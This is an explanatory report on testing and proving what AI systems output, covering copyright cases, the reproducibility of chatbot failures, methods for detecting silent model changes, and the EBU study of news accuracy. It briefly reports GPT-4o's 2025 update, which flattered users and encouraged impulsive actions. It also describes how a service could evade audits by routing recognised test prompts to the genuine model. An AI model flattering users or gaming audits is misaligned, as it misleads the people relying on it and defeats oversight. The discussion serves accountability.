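*Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 appeal decision on Google's digital library of books, is an important precedent for the New York case. Google let users search whole books but showed them only short snippets. Researchers working for the plaintiffs spent weeks running searches to see how much of a book they could piece together. The judges noted that even this effort yielded only scattered fragments amounting to "no more than 16%" of a book, and they ruled that Google's use was fair.

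The judges thus reasoned that if a plaintiff's paid researchers could get so little through determined testing, ordinary readers would get less. Judge Chhabria reasoned similarly in *Kadrey v. Meta* in 2025, noting that Meta's Llama model would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book even in response to prompts designed to force copying.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the brief that reported the 24 matches, applies this argument to news. OpenAI points out that the publishers' experts extracted on average less than 4.4 percent of an article, well below 16 percent. The comparison favors OpenAI because it compares an average with a maximum, and some articles may have yielded much more than 4.4 percent. Google had also designed its snippets so that nobody could join them into a continuous text, whereas a language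 model can produce a long unbroken passage, such as the 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*.

The most text that testers can extract from a model also depends on their methods. Researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models extracted far more text from books than the experts in *Kadrey* did with prompts, so the failure of one method does not prove that the text is not in the model. Judge Stein had not ruled on any of this by 11 November, when Hendrix reported that the judge would soon take up fair use.

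In November 2025, two European courts ruled in cases where rights holders had used AI outputs as evidence. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered whether Stability AI had infringed trade marks because its image generator, Stable Diffusion, produced pictures with imitations of Getty's watermarks. Getty's evidence included images that its own side had generated.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith considered the versions of Stable Diffusion separately. She found some infringement involving the watermark of iStock, a Getty brand, in early versions, and some involving the Getty Images watermark in version 2. For two later versions, XL and 1.6, she found no evidence that any user in the UK had generated either watermark, so the claim about them failed. She described her findings of infringement as "historic and extremely limited in scope".

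Smith distinguished what a model can do from what its users have encountered, so a watermark that only Getty's team had produced would not have been enough. She also assessed each version separately, so she did not attribute an old model's faults to a new one or discount them because the new one had improved.

Getty had also complained about copies of its photographs in the outputs, but it dropped that claim during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the copies. In December 2025 Smith allowed Getty to appeal on a different question, whether the model itself counts as an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

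The Munich Regional Court decided *GEMA v OpenAI* a week after the London judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. It used simple prompts asking for the words of a named song, and ChatGPT supplied much of the text. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the outputs because they had typed the prompts.

The court rejected this. It held OpenAI responsible because the company had chosen the training data, carried out the training and operated the models, and because such simple prompts had been enough to bring out the lyrics. It also found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The judgment was not final when the court announced it, and OpenAI could appeal.

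OpenAI's argument about users is stronger when the user supplies part of the work. Someone who pastes in three paragraphs of an article and asks for the fourth has done more to cause the copying than someone who asks for a song by its title. GEMA's prompts would also do well under the "realistic conditions" standard that Sag proposes for US courts, since many people ask for song lyrics. The prompts do not show how often ChatGPT copied songs in general, but GEMA did not need to show that because its claim concerned only nine songs.

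### Research made for a lawsuit

In the US, an expert's tests must also meet a standard of reliability before a jury can hear about them. The Supreme Court set that standard in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects, and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote in that court's 1995 opinion that one "very significant fact" was whether experts had done their research independently of the litigation or had developed their opinions in order to testify.

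Kozinski reasoned that independent researchers have less incentive to reach the conclusion a party needs. Under his opinion, a party can still present research done for a lawsuit, but it should offer other objective evidence that the method is sound, such as publication in a peer-reviewed journal. If it has none, its experts must explain precisely how they reached their conclusions and point to some outside source that supports their method. The plaintiffs' experts in *Daubert* could not do this, and the plaintiffs lost.

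By this standard, the most trustworthy tests in the Times case may be ones that neither side's expert ran. OpenAI began Project Giraffe, its study of regurgitation, more than a year before the Times sued. Its engineers had a practical reason to find out how often the models copied, and they were not preparing testimony. The results are still redacted. Hayes and colleagues' work on repeated sampling is also independent of the lawsuit, although most of the researchers worked for a developer with its own copyright worries.

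Kozinski made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis and DNA identification, whose main use is in court. Testing chatbots for copied text is hard to classify this way. Researchers study memorisation for scientific reasons, but few people outside a lawsuit would run 250 million prompts on the archives of particular newspapers. Judges would learn more by asking whether an expert used a method that others had already published than by asking who wanted the tests.

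The Supreme Court was much stricter in a footnote to *Exxon Shipping v. Baker*, a 2008 case about the punitive damages Exxon owed for the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Several mock-jury studies had suggested that such awards were unpredictable, which supported Exxon's argument. The Court declined to rely on them because Exxon had paid for part of the research. It did not discuss whether their methods were good, and it cut the damages from $2.5 billion to about $500 million on other grounds.

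The footnote makes sense for a court that had no practical way of testing the studies itself, but it would be a poor rule for a judge who can order the parties to produce data and let each side question the other's experts. If the court in New York applied the rule to both sides, it would lose almost every measurement of copying that the parties have made for the case.

It would also remove a study by the economist Avi Goldfarb, whom OpenAI hired to examine whether people visited the publishers' websites less after they started using ChatGPT. He found no effect. The publishers' experts criticise his analysis but, according to OpenAI, offer no measurements of their own. Stein would have hardly any data on lost traffic if he ignored Goldfarb's study because of who paid for it. Under Kozinski's approach, Goldfarb would have to explain his method in enough detail for the publishers to find any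 faults.

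## Why can a reported failure often not be reproduced, and how can it be proved?

Even when a tester explains a method in full, someone else who follows it may get a different result. Suppose the Saltmarsh Gazette publishes a prompt that it says made a chatbot copy 200 words of an article in March. In June the developer enters the same prompt and gets a refusal. Screenshots of the two results can't show whether the developer fixed the fault in the meantime, the results differed by chance, or the Gazette made up the answer.

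### Why the same prompt gives different answers

One cause is the randomness with which most chatbots pick tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the tokens it scores highest. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

When a model is choosing between only two tokens, halving the temperature squares the odds between them. Suppose that at each step of an article, the odds are 9 to 1 that the model picks the token the Gazette printed. The chance of 50 matching tokens in a row is then 0.9^50, or 0.5 percent. Halving the temperature raises the odds to 81 to 1 and the chance to 54 percent. A developer that repeats the test at the wrong temperature could therefore find almost no copying even if it had fixed nothing. API customers can often choose the temperature, but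 people using a chatbot app usually can't even see it.

At temperature zero the model always picks the top-scoring token, yet its answers can still vary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that servers process many users' requests in batches, and that the other requests in a batch slightly affect the numerical results. When two tokens nearly tie, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran two models on their own machines and compared the answers to 100 prompts with those from several API services offering the same models. Even with random choice switched off, the answers never matched exactly. A developer that can't reproduce the Gazette's answer word for word has therefore shown very little, and a fair repetition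 compares how often the failure occurs.

The remaining causes are changes to the system itself. A developer can replace the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or edit a chatbot app's hidden instructions. It can also add a filter, as OpenAI did for copied text, or send some requests to a different model. When a chatbot uses retrieval, its answer may change because a website has changed. A developer can also retire an old snapshot, after which outsiders can't repeat the test.

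| Cause | Who can see it | Does a named snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Anyone who repeats the prompt | No |
| Numerical differences between batches | Outsiders see the effect, but only the operator sees the batches | No |
| New weights | The developer, and outsiders who run statistical tests | Yes, if the name always leads to the same weights |
| New hidden instructions | The developer, unless it publishes them | No, if the developer adds them separately |
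| Output filter | The developer, though users may notice an answer that breaks off | No |
| Routing to another model | The developer | Only if every request reaches the named model |
| New retrieval results | The developer, the search company and users who can see the links | No |
| Retired snapshot | Everyone | No, and only the developer may still be able to run it |

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

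The best-known early study of model changes led to an argument over what kind of change it had found. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 became much more accurate. They attributed part of GPT-4's decline to a weaker tendency to reason step by step when asked.

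In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to the widespread conclusion that GPT-4 was getting worse. They argued that a model's capability is different from its behaviour, since a model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023), they also found that the test, which asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, was flawed because it used only prime numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the March version scored far higher. With 500 composite numbers, the apparent decline disappeared.

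The 51 percent figure can't come from that all-prime test, because a model that nearly always answers "composite" would score close to zero on it. It probably comes from a revised test with both kinds of number. If half the numbers were composite, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent. The June version scored barely higher than that, but the March version scored 84 percent, so it could distinguish many of the primes from the composites. The objection is therefore stronger against the original result than against the revised one.

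Even so, GPT-4 had not necessarily lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to bring the ability out. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

The same distinction matters when a developer says it has fixed a copying problem. If the Gazette's prompt stops working after an update, the model may no longer contain the article, or it may still contain it but need a different prompt to reproduce it. The two cases may be equally good for a user, but they are very different for a court that wants to know whether the model stores a copy.

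### Changes since 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it three days later. Anyone who recorded an alarming answer on 26 April might have been unable to reproduce it a week later, even though the product's name had not changed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), drawing on OpenAI's account, noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch. The name "GPT-4o" is therefore not enough to identify which version someone tested in ChatGPT.

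Anthropic's problems later that year didn't involve a new version. *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025) records that in September 2025 the company closed an investigation into poor answers from Claude and published a technical account of three faults. Willison (2025) reproduced the dates of two of them from the company's status page. One affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse in the last week. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3.

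*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. Routing errors sent some requests to misconfigured servers. At the peak rate, someone who repeated a prompt once would have had an 84 percent chance of missing the problem. Someone who repeated it ten times would still have had a 17 percent chance of missing it, if each request had an independent chance of reaching a faulty server. A user's complaint about a bad answer could therefore have been correct even if a colleague got a good one.

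Hidden instructions have also changed without warning. In 2025 the version of Grok on X ran with altered instructions on three occasions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these and a bad update for the third.

A request for a specific version of a model doesn't always go to that version. On 29 January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts openly available models, began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to the larger Ministral-3-14B. It recorded the change in its public changelog, but a tester whose program kept asking for the old model would have received answers from the new one.

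Two monitoring studies indicate how common changes are. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one company) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected models whose weights anyone can download. The 2026 study found changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The two studies monitored different endpoints with different methods, so the higher figure doesn't show that changes have become more frequent.

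None of the 37 suspected changes was at OpenAI's own API, where the researchers monitored 19 endpoints, including a GPT-4o snapshot dated August 2024, for a combined 6.9 years. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI keeps its named snapshots stable, although the researchers counted only large shifts, and the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year by the rule of three. The evidence doesn't apply to ChatGPT, or to OpenAI's models on other companies' servers. For example, the study flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

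The changes are only suspected, because the companies didn't confirm any of them. Lambda and Nebius told the researchers they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

A reported failure may also be hard to reproduce because the tester used a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 187 academic papers whose code used unofficial services that claimed to provide models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They checked 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's official service for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent, while the unofficial versions scored about 37 percent. If a critic used one of these versions and reported that Gemini gave bad medical advice, Google might be unable to reproduce the failure even though both sides were honest.

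### How an outsider can detect a change

An outsider can compare a system's answers from two dates with a two-sample test, which estimates how likely it is that both sets came from the same system. The method in Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, works like this when a tester suspects a change between March and June:

1. In March, the tester sends 25 prompts ten times each and saves the 250 answers. Gao and colleagues used fragments of Wikipedia articles and limited each answer to 50 tokens.
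2. In June, the tester sends the same prompts with the same settings and saves another 250 answers.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. It adds the average count for pairs within March to the average for pairs within June, then subtracts twice the average for pairs with one answer from each month.
5. It shuffles the March and June labels at random, recalculates the result, and repeats this 1,000 times.

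Suppose that, on average, two March answers agree at 12 positions, two June answers also agree at 12, and a March answer agrees with a June answer at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If only three of the 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, a difference that large would be very unlikely without a real change.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change. Gao and colleagues accepted a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and measured a median power of 77.4 percent against compressed or watermarked models. Power was much lower when the only change was storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. When a model had extra training on about 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even if the training was unrelated to the test prompts.

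They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released. They used a stricter threshold of 1 percent for this test, so the 31 endpoints should have produced fewer than one false alarm on average.

One of the three authors, Percy Liang, has a conflict of interest. He co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, while those of rivals such as Amazon and Perplexity failed some or all. The paper discloses his role and adds that the team didn't share its results with Together before publication. Endpoints from two other competitors, Microsoft and Deepinfra, also passed every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar and the code is public, so a company that disliked its result could repeat the test, and readers can largely check for themselves whether the conflict affected the results.

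Later methods need fewer requests or less text. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues sent a single letter, "x", and recorded these values for the first token of the reply. They averaged each token's values over several requests and compared the averages from two periods, again by shuffling the labels. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, checking hourly would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

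Only 23 percent of the endpoints reachable in a 2026 study returned log probabilities, so the study used near-ties instead. For a few prompts, the model scores two first tokens almost equally, so either can appear even at temperature zero. A slight change to the weights is usually enough to break the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

Three requests for one such prompt aren't enough, because if the two tokens are equally likely, three answers from an unchanged model will all agree a quarter of the time. With five prompts, the chance that all three answers agree on every prompt is (1/4)^5, or about one in 1,000. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used five prompts with three requests each.

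A third approach relies on models being bad at choosing at random. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to pick from short lists, such as numbers, letters or colours. They developed the method to catch resellers that substitute cheaper models, but it can also compare one service on two dates.

Suppose a model picks blue 700 times, red 200 times and green 100 times in March. In June it picks them 20, 20 and 10 times out of 50. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected for all six counts, where the expected counts are calculated as if nothing had changed. Here it is 19.9, and a value that high would occur by chance only about once in 20,000 times.

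The method combines the results for five questions so that strong evidence from one has a large influence. The combined statistic is the average of tan[π(1/2 − p_j)], where p_j is the probability of so large a difference arising by chance on question j. The method treats any p_j below 0.0001 as 0.0001. If the colour question reaches that minimum and the other four give an uninformative 0.5, the combined probability is 0.0005, still far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

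*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with services that use a model other than the one they claim, but only for some requests. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It then adjusts for any difference in temperature, which would affect all the answers, and counts the answers that are still very surprising.

The table gives each method's main results. Two of the studies report an AUC, the probability that the method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

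| Method | Requests per check | Result | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, comparing whole answers | 250 | Median power of 77.4 percent | The same settings on both dates |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025), log probabilities | 10 | AUC of 0.92 | An API that returns log probabilities |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026), near-ties | 15 | AUC of 0.90 | Prompts with near-ties, which they found at 78 percent of 131 endpoints |
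| Miao and colleagues, simple choices | 250 | Over 99.5 percent correct decisions for four models | 5,000 earlier answers for comparison |
| *API-TAIL*, surprising answers | 200 | Power of at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 settings when another model wrote 10 percent of the answers | A copy of the claimed model's weights |

### What these tests miss

All of these tests need a reference to compare with. For a closed model such as GPT-4 or Claude, that means answers from before the suspected change, which nobody can collect once the old version is gone. The 5,000 answers that Miao and colleagues use cost between 6 and 96 cents per model, and each later check cost less than 5 cents. So a newspaper that plans to publish a failure, or a developer that plans to dispute one, could easily collect reference answers on the day of the test.

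The tests also don't identify the cause of a change. Miao and colleagues altered the hidden instructions and settings of four models without changing the weights. Even small alterations often made GPT-6 Sol look like a different model, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 percent of the time. This is a problem for anyone accusing a reseller of fraud. It matters less in a dispute over a failed repetition, because new instructions can explain the difference just as new weights can.

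Partial changes are harder to detect. Cai and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' test to a service that used a compressed model for some of its answers. When the compressed model wrote 20 percent of the answers, the test gave a positive result about as often as it would have for an unchanged service.

Tolerating harmless variation reduces power further, because a test that must not raise false alarms over ordinary differences in temperature or hidden instructions needs a higher threshold. *API-TAIL* reports that with such a threshold, two earlier tests never detected a different model that wrote 10 percent of 200 answers. One was the test of Gao and colleagues. The other, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, checks where the service's answer ranks among about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. TokenRhythm adapted both tests itself for a comparison in which its own method performed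 best, so an independent repetition would be useful. Its method also can't test closed models, because outsiders don't have their weights.

A company can also evade a test that it recognises. Cai and colleagues point out that it could send familiar test prompts to the original model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. This matters in a lawsuit, where the developer may know the plaintiff's accounts and has often read the disputed prompts. Testers can reduce the risk by using new prompts and ordinary accounts.

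Finally, detecting a change doesn't show that it affected the reported failure. A developer might update its model's tone in April without affecting the copying. Conversely, a filter for copied text could end the copying without changing how the model picks a colour.

### How to prove what a system answered

A statistical test compares whole sets of answers, but a dispute often concerns a single answer. Anyone who can edit a web page can forge a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, and a newspaper that claims a chatbot copied its article already has the text it would need to do so. Several technical tools can make a record of an answer more trustworthy.

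A tester can prove that a transcript existed by a certain time, and that nobody has altered it since, by hashing and time-stamping it. A hash function turns a file into a short code. Changing a single letter of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same code. The tester can send the code to an independent service, which adds the time and a digital signature without seeing the transcript. This costs almost nothing.

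A time-stamp doesn't prove that the chatbot wrote the answer, because a tester can time-stamp an invented transcript as easily as a real one. It also doesn't prove that the transcript includes every attempt. If each record contains the hash of the one before it, removing a record from the middle breaks the chain, but the tester could have kept a second chain and never mentioned it.

The developer could use a secret key to sign each answer together with the prompt, time, settings and version name. Anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the answer came from someone with the developer's key, so a plaintiff couldn't have made it up and the developer couldn't plausibly deny it. The signature would remain valid even if the developer deleted its logs, as the publishers accuse OpenAI of doing with almost all its API logs.

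Signing an answer takes far less computing than generating it. The larger drawback for the developer is that signing would give its critics authenticated evidence against it. A signature also doesn't prove that the version name is correct. If a company's routing sends a request to the wrong model, its server could sign the answer under the requested model's name without anyone intending to deceive.

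**A snapshot held by a third party.** On the day it releases a model, the developer can give an independent organisation a copy of the weights and publish their hash. The organisation can later repeat a disputed prompt thousands of times, and can also calculate the probability of a copied passage directly, as Hayes and colleagues did. If the snapshot gives the Gazette's 200 words a probability of 20 percent, the Gazette's report is believable. If the probability is one in 10 billion, the model almost certainly didn't produce the passage from that prompt and those settings.

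The organisation may even be able to reproduce the exact answer if the developer recorded the seed, the number that determines the random choices. *DiFR* distinguishes this kind of check from tests that only compare an answer with the model's general tendencies. Small numerical differences still occur, so the organisation must allow for a few mismatched tokens.

Storing weights is cheap, but running a large model takes expensive chips, and a leak could expose the developer's most valuable secret. A copy of the weights also doesn't reproduce the whole product. The organisation needs the hidden instructions, the filter and any web pages the chatbot retrieved, all as they were on the date of the test. It also needs evidence that users were getting this version.

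Some recent processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights loaded there and signs it, a step called attestation. A user can compare this hash with the published one. This is stronger evidence than the developer's own signature, because the developer can't simply write in a version name.

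Cai and colleagues measured how much secure mode slows a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, secure mode reduced total output by 3 percent and lengthened the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15 percent. A busy service could probably tolerate this slowdown, though the effect may differ for a model that runs on many chips.

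Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They also need someone to inspect the software, because a correct hash proves little about a program that nobody has examined. The developer often controls the building that houses the machines, so their protection has to withstand people who can physically open them. An attestation covers only the requests that the secure machine handled. Unless every user can demand an attestation, a developer could route auditors' requests to that machine and everyone else's to ordinary servers.

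**Zero-knowledge proofs** are mathematical proofs that a calculation was correct, which anyone can check without seeing its secret parts. A developer could publish a hash-like commitment to its model's weights, then prove that those weights produced a particular answer without revealing them or requiring users to trust a chip.

The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, according to Chauvin and colleagues (2025). This was great progress, but still far too slow for a chatbot that has to reply within seconds. A developer that kept the weights and settings might still use such a system for a few disputed answers. The proof would cover only the calculation the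 developer chose to include, so a filter or a search step outside it would remain unproved. It also wouldn't show that other users received answers from the same weights.

### A repair, chance or a false report?

Suppose the Gazette made 200 attempts in March and got ten copies. In June the developer makes 60 attempts and gets none. If the two sets of attempts came from the same unchanged system, each copy would be equally likely to turn up in any of the 260. The chance that all ten would fall among the Gazette's 200 is 7 percent, so the developer's result could easily be luck. Had the developer made 200 attempts instead of 60 and still got no copies, the chance would be less than 0.1 percent.

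At that point chance is a poor explanation, but the developer may have fixed the fault or the report may have been false. Someone has to test the March version again to find out which.

| Evidence | If the developer repaired it | If the difference was chance | If the report was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of attempts on the March version | Copies appear | Copies appear | No copies |
| Thousands of attempts on the June version | Few copies or none | Copies appear at the same rate as in March | No copies |
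| Two-sample test of March and June answers | Usually finds a change, but may miss a new filter | Usually finds no change | May or may not find a change |
| Signature on the Gazette's answer, if the developer signs every answer | Valid | Valid | Missing or invalid |

It takes thousands of attempts because a rare failure can easily escape a short test.

A false report may be an honest mistake. The Gazette may have used a reseller that supplied another model, or left web search on by accident. In the second case, the March weights might never produce the passage, because the chatbot had copied it from a web page. An examiner who tested only the weights would wrongly conclude that the Gazette had invented the answer. A signed record listing the retrieved pages would prevent this error.

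If the developer has retired the March version and nobody else has a copy, outsiders may never be able to tell whether the failure was fixed or the report was false. The developer often still can, because it may have kept the weights and logs. If it says it couldn't reproduce the failure but tested only its current version, it has left out the most useful test. The Gazette deserves similar suspicion if it saved only a screenshot, since it could easily have saved a time-stamped transcript with the settings and version name.

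A false report is the least likely of the three explanations for the Times's Exhibit J. OpenAI complained about the number of attempts and the use of a bug, which implies that GPT-4 did produce the copied text. It is still unclear how often the exhibit's prompts worked in 2023. OpenAI could find out by running them several thousand times on that year's version of GPT-4, if it still has it.

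## How far can studies by broadcasters and other interested groups be trusted?

Exhibit J proved that GPT-4 could copy articles but did not establish how often it did. Public broadcasters set out to measure how often AI systems made errors in answers about the news.

In December 2024 the BBC put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search engine. According to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*, the BBC gave all four access to its website, told them to use BBC articles where possible, and had its own journalists grade the answers. The journalists found significant issues in 51 percent of the answers, PPC Land reported when the study came out in February 2025. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy, but perhaps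 not this much.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of 113 public broadcasters, then ran a larger version with the BBC. Twenty-two organisations in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions and another 353 answers to questions of local interest. The EBU's headline figures cover only the shared set, where 45 percent of answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had a sourcing problem and 20 percent had an accuracy problem.

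### How the broadcasters set up the test

The organisers listed the questions that BBC audiences searched for most, added data from the EBU, and kept the 30 that the most participating broadcasters had covered, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They did not choose questions for their difficulty. They also had to settle the list further in advance than the BBC did for its first study, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

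The prompts were less natural than the questions because the broadcasters put an instruction before each question, such as "Use NPR sources where possible." They wanted to see what the assistants did with their articles, but few ordinary users would type such an instruction.

The participants collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, starting a new chat for each question. They used the free versions with default settings, so ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity did not let free users choose a model. By the time the EBU published the study in October, ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-5, so the ChatGPT results were already for an older version.

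Many of the broadcasters normally block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages. They removed these blocks before the test and restored them afterwards, which should have given the assistants better material than they would have on an ordinary day. Search indexes built while the blocks were in force may still have lacked the articles. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK received answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity stating that NRK had not covered a topic or that its content was inaccessible.

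### What the 45 percent contains

The EBU published the number of faults it counted for each assistant, so readers can break down the headline figure. The last column of the table covers only the general question about factual accuracy, while the EBU's 20 percent also includes misquotation.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30 percent | 15 percent | 16 percent |
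| ChatGPT | 36 percent | 24 percent | 20 percent |
| Copilot | 37 percent | 15 percent | 18 percent |
| Gemini | 76 percent | 72 percent | 14 percent |
| All four | 45 percent | 31 percent | 17 percent |
| All except Gemini | 34 percent | 18 percent | 18 percent |

Without Gemini, the 45 percent figure falls to 34 percent. Gemini wrote a quarter of the answers but accounts for 483 of the 848 with significant sourcing problems. The journalists found that it had the fewest significant problems with factual accuracy, but someone who read only that it failed 76 percent of the time would probably assume that it got the news wrong more often than its rivals.

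Two problems accounted for most of Gemini's sourcing faults. It gave no link to any specific page in 42 percent of its answers, and in 54 percent it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, typically by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4 percent of answers. The EBU suggests that the instruction to use a broadcaster's sources may have led Gemini to claim that it used them when it had not. If so, much of the 76 percent results from wording that the testers added. The fault still matters to a broadcaster credited with claims it never made, but the rate may not apply to people who ask a question without that instruction.

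The EBU doesn't state how many answers had a significant issue other than sourcing, but its results for individual questions narrow the range. For the six questions that most often led to such issues, 38 to 48 percent of answers had one. For the six that least often did, the figure was 9 to 18 percent. The other 18 questions must lie between 18 and 38 percent. If each question received about the same number of answers, the average over all 30 is between 23 and 35 percent.

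The 20 percent figure for accuracy is more robust than the 45 percent figure. It doesn't depend on Gemini, since all four assistants were between 18 and 22 percent, or on how an assistant presents its links. It is also closer to what most readers would call an error. The EBU could have chosen a more alarming headline, since 81 percent of answers had at least a minor issue.

### Who graded the answers

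The graders were 271 journalists who worked for the participating broadcasters, and each assessed about 11 answers on average. The organisers removed the assistants' names before the journalists saw the answers. This makes the ranking of the four products more credible, although a journalist might have recognised Copilot from its short answers or Gemini from its odd way of citing sources.

Hiding the names does much less to protect the overall rate from bias, because every grader knew that an AI system had written the answer, and many of the answers cited the grader's own employer. The organisers could have mixed in some answers written by people to see how often journalists found significant issues in those. Without such a comparison, nobody knows how often this grading would find significant issues in competent human summaries. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations occasionally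 make the same types of errors.

Journalists marked an issue as significant if it could materially mislead a reader or otherwise had a material effect. The published examples suggest that some of these decisions took more judgment than others. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, a month after he died. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Any reader can confirm those errors without relying on the journalists who found them. The Dutch broadcaster NOS made a more subjective objection to ChatGPT's phrase "positive developments" in an answer on climate change, because "positive" is a value judgment and readers might attribute it to NOS. A grader from outside broadcasting might not have objected.

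The EBU gave the journalists written and video briefings with worked examples. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked that every significant issue was supported by evidence and correctly classified, and the central team did a further check. These checks could remove issues that had been marked unfairly but were not designed to find faults journalists had missed, so they may have lowered the reported rate of significant issues. The method appendix doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

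That figure would have been useful, because the broadcasters' results differ widely. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another. Each graded about 120 answers, and if the true rate were 45 percent everywhere, chance alone would put nearly all the results between 36 and 54 percent. Assistants may be worse in some languages, but some newsrooms may also grade more strictly than others, as the EBU acknowledges. ARD, ZDF and SRF all graded answers in German, so they could have exchanged a batch and measured how much their grading differed.

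### What the broadcasters had at stake

The broadcasters want rules for AI news and control over their work, including payment for its use, and a high error rate helps their case. The demands in the EBU report include a say over whether and how assistants use publishers' content, prominent links in an agreed format, and action from regulators. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said that it and its members were pressing European and national regulators to enforce existing laws.

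Some participants also had disputes with particular companies. CBC and Radio-Canada, Canada's public broadcasters, were among the media organisations suing OpenAI while their journalists graded ChatGPT. The EBU mentions the lawsuit when discussing why ChatGPT cited Wikipedia so often in its answers to Radio-Canada, but does not present it as a conflict of interest. Any bias from the lawsuit could not have changed the results much, because the two broadcasters graded only about 60 of ChatGPT's 678 answers. Even if they had failed every one, ChatGPT's failure rate would be about six percentage points too high and the overall rate less than two points too high.

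The BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action in June 2025, demanding that it stop using BBC content and offer compensation. Yet Perplexity had the lowest rate of significant issues in the study the BBC helped lead. Hostility to Perplexity is unlikely to have produced that result.

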